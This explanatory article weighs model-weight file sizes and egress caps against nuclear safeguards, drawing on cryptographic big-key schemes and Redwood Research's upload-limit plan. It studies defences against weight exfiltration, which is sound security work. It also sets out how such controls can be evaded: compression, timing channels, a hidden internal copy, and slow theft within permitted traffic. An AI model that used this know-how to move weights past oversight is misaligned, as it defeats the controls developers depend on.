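# File size of frontier model weights compared with the mass of fissile material as a barrier to theft

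## Model weights, their file sizes and limits on outgoing data

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is stored as a very large file of numbers. On the usual assumption, a thief needs the whole file and has to move it out through the connection between the computers that hold it and the outside world. Some security researchers and AI companies want to limit the speed of that connection so that the file is slow to remove, roughly as a heavy object is. The comparison is with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because a bomb-maker needs kilograms of either and has to get them past a guarded door. How well file size can serve as a barrier in place of mass depends first on how big the file is and how fast it can be transferred.

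### What a thief gets

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters, and training sets their values. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens in the first stage of training (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word). The result is a file that fits on one ordinary hard drive. After training, the values stay fixed, and the model produces an answer by doing arithmetic on the user's text and the weights.

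Anyone who has the file therefore has nearly everything needed to run the model. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download, show this. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, contrasts them with closed models, which customers reach only through a paid interface to the company's servers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) noted that the flagship was now available for independent deployment. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists two short commands for this, one to install a free serving program and one to start the model. Open releases also come with a description of how the numbers fit together, which a thief who took only a closed model's weights would lack, but the description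 is short, and the thief could probably copy it in the same theft or reconstruct it.

A thief would also need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, is far too big for a typical laptop, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, and Moonshot recommends a "supernode", a large group of AI chips that work as one machine. That rules out a hobbyist at home but hardly rules out a state or a rival AI company, the thieves that people in this field worry about most.

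Theft of the weights matters because some of a company's safeguards are outside the weights file. A company that serves its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous answers and close accounts. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without these controls, and nobody can recall the copy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this reason for protecting weights when it announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying that whoever obtains them could use the model "without deployment protections". Security specialists call such a theft exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. In a policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed exfiltration of a model's weights and malicious tampering with them among the events that the law should treat as a "critical safety incident".

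### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the storage that each one takes:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters, the formula gives 2 terabytes (1 TB is a trillion bytes) at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits per parameter, called quantization, rounds the numbers more coarsely and makes the model somewhat less accurate. The loss is often small enough that developers accept it in order to use cheaper hardware.

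Models with the same parameter count can therefore differ in file size by a factor of four, depending on how many bits store each parameter. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, as the reporter 问舟 (2026) calculated in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology site ITHome.

Actual downloads are slightly larger than the 4-bit figure. Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot publishes it in a 4-bit format, but the software developer Simon Willison recorded a download of 1.56 TB on his weblog, or about 4.5 bits per parameter (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The excess is probably there because the format, MXFP4, stores one shared scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per parameter, and because developers commonly keep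 a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. DeepSeek's files show the same pattern. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, gives 865 gigabytes (GB, a billion bytes) for the larger of the two models that DeepSeek released in April and 160 GB for the smaller, and Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, gives 893 GB for the August update.

| Model (2026) | Parameters | File size | Bits per parameter | Source for the size |
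|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | about 1.4 TB, calculated | 4, assumed | 问舟 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (August) | 1.7 trillion | 893 GB | 4.2 | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April) | 284 billion | 160 GB | 4.5 | Willison |

Parameter counts are rising quickly. In April 2026 Willison thought DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model yet, ahead of an earlier Kimi model with 1.1 trillion. Three months later Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion. File sizes have not kept pace because each parameter is now stored in fewer bits. Kimi K3 takes up less disk space than a one-trillion-parameter model would at 16 bits per parameter. Anyone relying on files to grow as models improve has to account for both trends.

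The size of a model's file depends on its total parameter count, but many large models also have a much smaller count of "activated" parameters. Kimi K3, for example, is a "mixture of experts" whose network contains 896 specialised blocks, or experts, and uses only 16 of them for any given token. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion activated parameters and 2.8 trillion in total. The activated count determines how much arithmetic each token requires, but a working copy needs all 896 experts because the next token may use different ones.

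For closed models the evidence is thin, since the companies rarely publish parameter counts. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) mentions "multi-terabyte model weights" without naming a model or precision. Two terabytes could hold one trillion parameters at 16 bits or four trillion at 4 bits. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) used 1 TB as a round figure for a frontier model. A reader replied with numbers Elon Musk had given for the models of his company xAI, which were 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4 and a planned 6 trillion for Grok-5. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, Grok-3 and Grok-4 would each take up 1.5 to 3 TB, and Grok-5 would take up 3 to 6 TB. The reader suggested 1 to 10 TB as a reasonable range for frontier models, and the post's author largely agreed. The range is a guess from a comment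 thread, but it fits both Anthropic's phrase and the sizes of the open models.

### How long the file takes to leave

Egress is data leaving a protected group of computers. The time that a file needs to get out follows from its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ rate in bits per second

The formula includes a factor of 8 because engineers measure files in bytes and network speeds in bits. Confusing the two units therefore gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 8. Sending 1 TB takes under 12 days at a limit of one megabyte per second, but about 93 days at one megabit per second. The next table applies the formula to a 1 TB file, the Kimi K3 download and a model with the same 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each.

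| Connection | 1 TB | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 2 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 12.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 days | 52 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days | 17 months |

These times are the thief's best case, since they assume that the stolen file has the whole connection to itself from start to finish.

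The top row describes ordinary equipment. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a small experiment on another use of bandwidth limits, in which a single 100-gigabit line joined two rented machines with two AI chips each. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second while they trained a model. At 2 gigabytes per second, 1 TB crosses in a little over eight minutes. AI data centres have fast links because machines that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, one per parameter. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the paper puts a single round of corrections at 1.342 TB in 16-bit numbers. A network that can carry that much every few seconds would not hinder a thief copying the same amount of data once.

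File size delays theft only when someone limits how fast data can leave. Transfer time then rises in proportion to the slowdown, so a connection a thousand times slower makes the theft take a thousand times longer.

An egress cap is a limit on how much data may leave a system in a given time. In a 2024 post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect model weights. Rinberg and colleagues explain the idea with an AI chip connected to the outside by a single wire that carries at most 100 GB a day. Even an attacker with complete control of the chip would need ten days to remove a 1 TB model and nearly sixteen to remove the Kimi K3 file. A rate of 100 GB a day is a little over 9 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

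The wire described above caps outgoing data in hardware. Software can also enforce a cap, and a company can install it on its existing network much sooner, but an attacker who gains control of the machine running the software can switch the cap off. Any cap must also be high enough to let the model's answers reach paying customers.

When Sarbakysh and Moskvin restricted traffic between their machines to one megabyte per second, serving text, images and video stayed under the limit, but the initial loading of the model onto the chips exceeded it. A cap at the outer boundary that counts only outgoing data avoids this problem, because new weights can come in at full speed and traffic between the machines inside is not limited.

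Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights. In its May 2025 announcement, it listed "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures and explained that such limits turn the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. Anthropic gave no rate, but it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected removal very difficult, which suggests that they were not yet that low in 2025. By February 2026, it was listing the controls first among ten notable protections for its weights, though it said only that they make large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Anthropic designed its overall security programme to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. States that can exploit previously unknown software flaws and sophisticated insiders are outside the programme's scope.

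### Why the method suits weights

Anthropic singles out the egress cap as more specific to protecting weights, because it works only when the data being protected is large. Most of the other protections on Anthropic's list would work for any secret. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved programs, and administrators have to log in again every hour.

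The usual targets of computer theft are small. A strong cryptographic key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes, and takes about a quarter of a millisecond to send at one megabit per second. A password is shorter still. A large company's source code is bulkier, but ten million lines at 40 characters each come to 400 megabytes, which would take 53 minutes to send at the same rate, or considerably less with ordinary compression. Sending 1 TB of weights at that rate would take three months. A company with a strict limit on outgoing data therefore still has to protect its keys and code by other means.

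A cap on outgoing data would also slow the theft of other large secrets, such as customer databases and unreleased films, which run to terabytes. But a thief with half of a customer database can sell the records in it, while half of a model's weights, taken at random, will probably not produce any sensible text. The thief therefore gains little until the transfer is nearly complete. Weights most resemble the material for a bomb in this respect, because a quantity below the minimum does not make a smaller explosion.

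People disagree about how much protection a cap on outgoing data gives. On the most optimistic view, a tight enough cap makes theft over the network infeasible, because the transfer would take too long to be worth attempting. Others value a cap mainly because it gives defenders time to notice a slow theft and stop it. Sceptics reply that a thief can undo much of this protection by compressing the weights to well below their stored size before sending them.

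## What mass and bulk do in nuclear security

All three views treat file size as a substitute for mass, but mass helps nuclear security in three ways. A bomb needs a minimum amount of material, the holder can detect a loss by weighing the material, and some forms of it are too heavy for a thief to carry away. File size may be a good substitute for mass in one of these respects and a poor one in another.

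### The minimum for a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert material to weapons. It plans inspections around the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Less enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, so its significant quantity is higher, at 75 kg of uranium-235. For natural uranium it is 10 tonnes.

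A significant quantity includes an allowance for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture, so a bomb-maker who lost little might need less. It is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

The rules for guarding material against thieves become strict well below these amounts. INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, sorts material into three categories in a table that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints in its regulations as *Appendix M to Part 110*. The strictest category starts at 2 kg of plutonium (a quarter of a significant quantity) or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (a fifth). The lowest category starts at 15 grams. Such low limits make sense because nuclear material is interchangeable, so a buyer can put plutonium from four small thefts into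 one bomb.

The known thefts of fissile material in the decade after the Soviet collapse did not, even together, yield enough for one bomb. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists 18 cases from that decade that involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In one of them, workers in the Chelyabinsk region tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium and failed. The uranium in the other cases contained about 11 kg of uranium-235 in total, less than half of a significant quantity. That total is a minimum, because Potter and Sokova thought it highly probable that the real number of thefts was much larger.

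### Weighing what remains

A site that handles nuclear material takes a physical inventory from time to time and compares it with the books:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and then finds 89 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. When the stock consists of whole fuel assemblies or sealed containers, inspectors can count them, and any discrepancy points to a mistake or a theft. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error, so the books rarely balance exactly even when nothing has been stolen.

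The IAEA publishes the error it expects for each type of plant, as a percentage of the material. The error is 0.3 percent for a plant that makes uranium fuel and 1 percent for a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If 800 kg of plutonium pass through a reprocessing plant between two inventories, the standard error is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives 5 percent as the usual ceiling on false alarms and 90 percent as a "high" probability of detection. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors at the 800 kg plant would have to ignore any shortfall under about 13 kg (1.645 standard errors, if the errors follow a normal distribution). A theft of 8 kg would then set off the alarm only about one time in four. For a 90 percent chance of detecting that loss, the plant could process no more than about 270 kg between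 inventories.

Inspectors also distinguish between "abrupt" and "protracted" diversion. In an abrupt diversion, someone takes a significant quantity at once, and extra checks between the main inventories can reveal the gap. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity by the next inventory, and the only evidence may be a slightly worse balance than usual. The IAEA therefore adds up the unaccounted material over several periods, because random errors partly cancel over the years while losses from steady theft accumulate. However, a scale that always reads slightly wrong produces the same pattern as steady theft.

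How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how quickly a government could turn it into bomb components. The next table compares the IAEA's estimates of that time with its standard detection goals from 2001.

| Material | Time to convert into metal bomb components | Goal for detecting an abrupt diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
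| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume the government has already built and tested everything else it needs. On that assumption, the goal for metal is too slow, because the components could be ready two or three weeks before an inspector notices the metal is missing.

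### The theft at Luch

A 1992 theft at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a reactor research centre in Podolsk, south of Moscow, shows how accounting can fail. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer who had worked there for more than 25 years, weighed uranium enriched to about 90 percent, kept the records and issued the material to research teams. When inflation wiped out the value of his salary that year, he remembered a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium.

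Smirnov described his method in a 1996 interview with the American documentary series Frontline. While his colleagues were out smoking, he filled one or two small sample vials with uranium powder, each holding about 60 grams. He wiped the vial with a chemical solution, checked it with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper and took it home, where he emptied it into a jar on his balcony. The next day he brought the vial and the wrapping back and put them with the waste for burning. Camp counts 25 to 30 thefts in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. Smirnov remembered the thefts lasting three and a half months, while Potter and Sokova say five. Investigators later weighed the stolen powder at 1,538 grams.

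The theft did not show up in the centre's books because Luch allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3 percent, and Smirnov found that a careful worker lost less than that and could keep the difference. Camp, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the limit unusually high and puts the stolen uranium at 1 percent of the facility's material. If both percentages are right, the allowance came to about 4.5 kg, and Smirnov could have taken three times what he did without exceeding it. In any case, he weighed the uranium himself. A second person in the room would probably have stopped him, and a radiation detector at the gate might have, but Luch had neither, and nobody searched his bag.

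Police caught him by accident on 9 October 1992. He was at Podolsk station, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, and stopped to greet some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from a factory. Officers detained the whole group and found his lead-lined containers. He had hoped to get at most 500 dollars, two years' pay, to replace an old refrigerator and stove. A court gave him three years' probation.

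Of the three ways mass can help, only the minimum amount needed for a bomb limited the harm in Smirnov's case. The uranium was easy to carry and the accounting did not reveal the loss, but the 1,538 grams he took contained at most 1.4 kg of uranium-235, about one-eighteenth of a significant quantity. At his pace, he would have needed another five to eight years to collect the rest. His case is typical in that the thief was an insider and nobody noticed that material was missing. According to a US government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), almost every known theft of nuclear material involved an insider. At most two of the 18 cases in Potter and Sokova's table came to light because somebody noticed missing material. Most of the others ended with a police sting, a tip-off or a chance discovery.

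### Carrying it away

Separated plutonium and uranium are dense, so several kilograms take up little space. Plutonium metal is nearly twenty times as dense as water, and 8 kg fills about 0.4 litres, slightly more than a can of soft drink. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Excess Plutonium Disposition* (2015) points out that the plutonium for a crude bomb is light enough to carry easily and does not immediately injure the thief. Vaults and guards therefore have to provide nearly all of the protection.

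Spent fuel, by contrast, leaves a power reactor in assemblies, bundles of metal rods about four metres long. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Evaluating Pu Disposition Forms Against the Standard*, a typical assembly weighs 250 or 670 kg, depending on the type of reactor, and contains 2.5 or 6 kg of plutonium. A thief who wanted 8 kg of plutonium would therefore have to remove at least a tonne of fuel. Thirty years after leaving the reactor, one of the larger assemblies still delivers a dose of about 800 rem per hour at one metre, so an hour beside it without shielding would probably be fatal.

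After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more weapons plutonium than they wanted. In 1994 a National Academy of Sciences committee proposed the "spent-fuel standard", under which any method of disposing of this surplus should leave it "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in civilian spent fuel. The committee saw little point in protecting the surplus better than that, because many hundreds of tonnes of plutonium already existed in spent fuel. A later panel set out how to apply the standard in *The Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium* (National Academy of Sciences, 2000).

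The panel considered only the properties of the object that a thief would have to remove. It explained in the chapter *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard* that guards, alarms and vaults did not count towards the standard, and neither did ordinary shipping casks, because thieves can cut or blast off the lid in minutes. The panel argued that if surroundings counted, bare plutonium ingots in a strong enough vault would pass. Its practical reason was that vaults and guards may be less reliable than physical properties, and were certainly less reliable in Russia.

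Mass and bulk were one of eleven barriers that the panel rated as zero, low, moderate or high in importance. They matter little or not at all against a government that wants its own plutonium back, since it has the equipment to move objects of any weight. The panel rated them "moderate" against thieves, because thieves need more equipment to move a heavy object and are easier to notice. It also rated radiation only "moderate", because thieves who took modest precautions would not collapse immediately, and some might accept the dose or not know about it.

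The panel rated two related barriers "high". One was a low concentration of plutonium, which increases the total weight thieves must remove, even if they can divide it into small loads. The other was the difficulty of stripping away the bulk at the scene of the theft. By that reasoning, an object's weight offers little protection if a thief can quickly cut out the valuable part.

A fuel assembly from the Canadian CANDU reactor weighs only 24 kg, and the panel concluded that plutonium in this form would fail the standard. One proposal was to lock 40 modified assemblies into a welded rack weighing about a tonne. The panel accepted that the rack was as heavy as typical spent fuel but thought thieves might find it worthwhile to break it up, and rated the proposal as marginal.

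### The cans in the canister

The main dispute was over the leading American design for storing the plutonium as waste. The Department of Energy would mix plutonium into ceramic pucks, with 52.5 grams in each, and seal 20 pucks in a steel can. It would then fix 28 cans to a frame inside a canister three metres tall and pour in molten glass containing highly radioactive waste. The filled canister would weigh about 2,500 kg. It would give off about 500 rem per hour at one metre if the department could obtain enough radioactive caesium for the glass. On mass and bulk alone, the panel rated it better than spent fuel.

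But the radioactive waste was in the glass, not in the pucks. A can that came free of the glass would be only weakly radioactive and, at 13.6 kg, light enough for one person to carry. Eight cans would weigh 109 kg and hold 8.4 kg of plutonium, slightly more than a significant quantity.

A "Red Team" at Sandia, assigned to find the best way to attack an early version of the design, argued that skilled attackers with shaped explosive charges could separate the cans from the glass quite quickly. The designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied that they had since strengthened the canister, and that thieves would probably not have time for the several rounds of cutting or blasting needed to break into it. They thought an explosion strong enough to remove the glass would probably also shatter the pucks and scatter the plutonium too widely to collect. *The spent fuel standard*, another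 defence of the design, objected that critics were reading the standard too narrowly and should compare the total barrier with that of spent fuel.

Nobody had tested the new version. Some of the Sandia team briefly reviewed the design again and approved of the changes, but they also wanted tests before anyone relied on it. Without test results, the National Academy of Sciences panel could only place the design's resistance to such an attack somewhere between comparable with spent fuel and much worse. The panel made its overall approval depend on tests, and on additives that would make it easier to detect anyone extracting the plutonium. If the design failed, the panel suggested, among other remedies, replacing the pucks with small pellets scattered through the glass, so that thieves could not easily leave the bulk behind.

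### What carries over to model weights

File size works as a threshold only if a partial or shrunken copy is useless to the thief. Physics largely determines the minimum useful amount of plutonium, and the IAEA published the same significant quantities in 2001 and 2022. Models have no comparable fixed minimum. Developers already shrink their models by quantizing them, and a thief may accept a worse model than a paying customer would. Weights are safer than fissile material in one respect, because a thief can combine uranium from two laboratories but cannot combine pieces of two unrelated models into a working one.

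Weighing nuclear material can reveal that some is missing, even years after a theft. In 1997, Russian inspectors established that about 2 kg of highly enriched uranium had disappeared from a research institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, at some point since 1992. An inventory of model weights would find nothing missing, because a thief who copies them leaves the original file complete. A company that fails to notice the transfer has only whatever traces remain in its logs.

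A company can measure the data leaving its network, which is closer to using a detector at the gate than a scale in the vault. Unlike weighing, this involves little measurement error, because a network device can count outgoing bytes almost exactly. But the count does not distinguish a customer's answer from a piece of the weights, so permitted output could hide a slow theft much as permitted losses hid Smirnov's.

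Defenders also have less time to respond to a theft of weights. After a theft of plutonium metal, they have at least the week or more it takes to make weapon components. A thief with suitable hardware can run a model almost as soon as the transfer finishes, so an alarm is of little use unless it comes during the transfer.

The closest parallel between mass and file size is that both can make something hard to carry, but file size does so only under some conditions. A spent fuel assembly weighs 670 kg wherever it is taken, while a 1 TB file is hard to move only through a capped connection and fits easily on a pocket-sized drive. The file would not meet the spent-fuel standard, because very little of its protection comes from the file itself rather than its surroundings. A better nuclear comparison is separated plutonium in a vault with a very narrow door, which can be secure only if the door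 stays narrow and there is no other way out.

The Academy's concern about stripping away bulk on site also applies to weights, because an attacker can try to compress the file before sending it. The protection from file size, like that from the canister, depends on how much of the bulk the thief can leave behind.

### The argument from copying

The ease of copying model weights may seem to make the comparison with fissile material invalid. A thief who sells 8 kg of plutonium no longer has it, and the buyer cannot turn it into 16 kg. Stolen weights can be sold repeatedly on the same day, and the thief can keep a copy and run the model on as many machines as he can afford. On this argument, methods that work for a scarce and heavy material cannot protect something that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

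Copying the weights helps a thief only after one complete copy is outside the data centre. An intruder who makes a thousand copies on the servers inside still has to move a full copy out, and an egress cap is meant only to hinder that transfer. Copying does defeat accounting, however, because the original stays in place and nothing is missing from the inventory.

Copying also makes a single security failure more serious. Police ended Smirnov's theft by seizing his uranium, but nobody can recall a stolen model. Copying also adds places to defend. If a government divides 80 kg of plutonium equally among ten sites, a thief who robs one gets 8 kg. A company that runs one model in ten data centres keeps a full copy in each, so a thief can steal the whole model from the one with the weakest protection.

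## The view that a cap can make network theft infeasible

The optimistic view rests on a limit that no amount of hacking skill can change. If only 10 GB leave a data centre, a thief has at most 10 GB of anything. The example comes from *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the research paper that Rinberg and colleagues summarised in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. In general:

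data stolen ≤ cap × time

A connection that carries n bits can deliver at most 2ⁿ different messages, so a thief who encrypts the stolen data or hides it in pictures still gets no more than n bits out. This limit holds even if the thief controls every computer inside the network, provided that the cap works and the data has no other way out.

Most computer security tries to keep intruders out, which is hard to guarantee against a capable government. Cryptographers faced the same problem with secret keys twenty years ago, and some responded by making the keys very large.

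### Keys too large to steal

A server that checks passwords usually stores a scrambled version of each one. The file is small, so an intruder can copy it quickly and then try every word in a dictionary offline until one produces a match. Di Crescenzo, Lipton and Walfish (2006), in *Perfectly Secure Password Protocols in the Bounded Retrieval Model*, proposed a password file so large that an intruder could not retrieve it in any reasonable time, or could not do so unnoticed. The server would read only a small part of the file at each login. Their "bounded retrieval model" assumes that the intruder has unlimited computing power but can retrieve only a fixed amount of the stored data. They thought this realistic because storage was cheap and bandwidth was scarce. They excluded intruders who control the server completely, since these could read the passwords as users sent them.

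*Intrusion-Resilience Via the Bounded-Storage Model* (Dziembowski, 2006) independently proposed a similar model with a stronger intruder. A virus takes full control of a user's machine and can perform any feasible computation on a 5 GB secret key, but it can send out only about 0.5 GB before the user removes it. If the key were an ordinary 1 KB, the virus could post all of it to a public newsgroup. The scheme gives no protection during the break-in, when the intruder can impersonate the user. After the user removes the virus, new sessions are safe because the intruder still lacks most of the key.

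Both schemes rely on a slow connection or an alert defender. *Intrusion-Resilient Authentication in the Limited Communication Model* (Cash, Ding and colleagues, 2005) builds the limit into the equipment by storing the key on hardware that is fast enough for the owner but too slow for a virus to read much of the key before someone notices. In one of its examples, an intruder would need 700 days to compromise a key on a 128 GB drive, which is only about 180 MB a day even if the intruder needed the whole drive. The Cryptology ePrint Archive has listed the paper as withdrawn since 2007, so the figure is best taken as an illustration.

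Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, turned the idea into a general encryption scheme and calculated how much protection it gives. Two people share a random key of, say, 1 TB. To encrypt a message, the sender's computer does the following:

1. It picks a short random number and puts it through a hash function, a standard scrambling procedure, to get a list of about 500 positions in the key.
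2. It reads the single bit at each of those positions.
3. It scrambles the 500 bits into a short key of the usual kind and encrypts the message with that.
4. It sends the random number along with the message, so that the recipient can look up the same positions.

Each message uses a new list. The large key takes up storage space but adds hardly any time, because the computer reads only a few hundred bits of it.

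An intruder who has stolen part of the large key has to work out all 500 bits to get the short one. The paper's main result is a limit on the chance of doing so, which is approximately

chance of success = 2^(−p × w)

where p is the number of positions and w depends on how much of the key the intruder has taken. The value of w is about 0.55 after the theft of a tenth of the key and 0.17 after the theft of half. With 500 positions, an intruder who holds 100 GB of a 1 TB key has at most about one chance in 2²⁷⁴, which is hopeless. For an intruder with 500 GB it is about one in 2⁸⁴, which is lower than cryptographers like, but reading about 760 positions brings it back to the usual standard of one in 2¹²⁸.

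The result holds whatever the intruder computes before sending anything. This matters because copying out part of the key is not the best attack, as Bellare and colleagues show with a 7-bit key from which 4 bits may leak. An intruder who sends the first four bits can then guess a randomly chosen bit of the key correctly 79 percent of the time. But there are 16 seven-bit patterns such that every possible key differs from one of them in at most one bit. An intruder who uses the four bits to identify the nearest pattern guesses correctly 87.5 percent of the time.

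Later work made such schemes faster and more varied. Bellare and Dai (2017) had the computer read the large key in blocks instead of single bits, so that it needs fewer reads. *IBE with Incompressible Master Secret and Small Identity Secrets* (2022) applies the idea to systems in which one central secret generates all users' private keys. The central secret is large and cannot be compressed, but each user's key stays small.

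### Why weights already have this property

Bellare and colleagues quote a 2013 talk by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who assumed that undetectable malware was already inside company networks but could send data out only through a very narrow channel. Shamir wanted Coca-Cola to keep its secret formula in a file of a terabyte instead of a kilobyte, which would take a great deal of padding. A frontier model reaches that size without padding because capable models have many parameters. A cap on outgoing data is also compatible with legitimate use of the model, since the chips read the weights over fast connections inside the data centre and only the answers have to leave.

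The proofs do not apply to weights, however. A large key is random, so an intruder cannot compress it, and 100 GB of data can never convey more than a tenth of a 1 TB key. Weights are compressible, so a thief may need to send less than the full file. There is also no theorem about what someone can do with part of a model, whereas Bellare and colleagues can quantify the value of half a key.

The limit also has to be at the edge of the data centre, not in the storage. Cash and colleagues could put a key on slow storage because the key's owner rarely needs much of it. Slow storage would make a model useless, because generating each token requires reading so much of its weights (more than 50 GB in the case of Kimi K3).

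In 2006, bandwidth was often already a bottleneck. Di Crescenzo and colleagues noted that even a fast connection could need minutes to transfer 1 GB. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would now move the 128 GB key in about ten seconds, so a company that wants to rely on limited bandwidth has to impose the limit itself.

### Greenblatt's two data centres

The most detailed plan for protecting weights with an upload cap is Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Redwood Research, an American non-profit that works on AI safety. Greenblatt described the general idea as well known and credited colleagues with several of the details.

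The plan keeps the weights in an inner data centre, which runs the model, while an outer data centre deals with customers. The outer data centre gives each customer's question a number and passes both inwards. It already has the question, so the inner data centre sends back only the answer and the number. This reduces outgoing traffic, because questions and documents often make up most of the text a model handles. Greenblatt would also compress the answers before they cross, using a weaker model that both data centres hold and whose theft the company could tolerate.

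Much of what a model writes never has to leave the inner data centre. Many models reason at length before they answer, and users often don't need to see that reasoning. A company may also have the model write several drafts and choose the best, and the rest can stay inside. Greenblatt would store this material for later inspection and have another AI system check it. Researchers at the company, who can generate as much text as many customers, would work in a third data centre next to the inner one. It would have its own limit on what could leave for the outside world, so researchers could analyse large amounts of output without sending it across the outer boundary.

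All outgoing data would pass through a few cables. Greenblatt suggested several safeguards for them:

- The cables would be physically incapable of carrying data quickly, so that removing the weights would take a long time even if every other safeguard failed.
- Splitters on the optical fibre would send a copy of the signal to several separate meters, each of which would count the outgoing data independently.
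- Some meters would come from a different manufacturing process from ordinary network equipment, in case an attacker had tampered with the usual chips. They would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read.
- Incoming data, which is likely to be much larger in volume, would use cables that carry signals in one direction only. Greenblatt did not know how easy these would be to build.

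To hide a large transfer, an attacker would have to defeat all the meters, and the slow cable would still limit the transfer's speed. The meters count the data without interpreting it, so they can be simple enough to build from scratch. However, an intruder can send information through the timing of messages as well as their contents. Greenblatt thought a company could keep this leak negligible, but perhaps only if the machines operating the cables were secure.

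Greenblatt also proposed changing the weights regularly without changing what the model does. This is possible because the order of the artificial neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a company can shuffle them along with their connections. A thief who copied a little of the file each week would then collect pieces that did not fit together, unless the thief put the neurons back into a standard order after every shuffle, which may be hard to do unnoticed. The measure would be much less effective against an intruder who could hide a complete copy on a machine inside the network and send out pieces of that copy.

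The rest of the plan calls for thick walls, a single entrance and searches of staff as they leave, because a cap on data sent over cables does not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

Greenblatt thought the plan would probably fall short of the optimistic view, at least at low cost. The post's estimates were about a 25 percent chance that the plan could fairly cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security to obtain the weights, and about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. The post took about four hours to write, after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion. Greenblatt did not claim to be a security expert and had discussed the general idea with experts, but none had reviewed the post.

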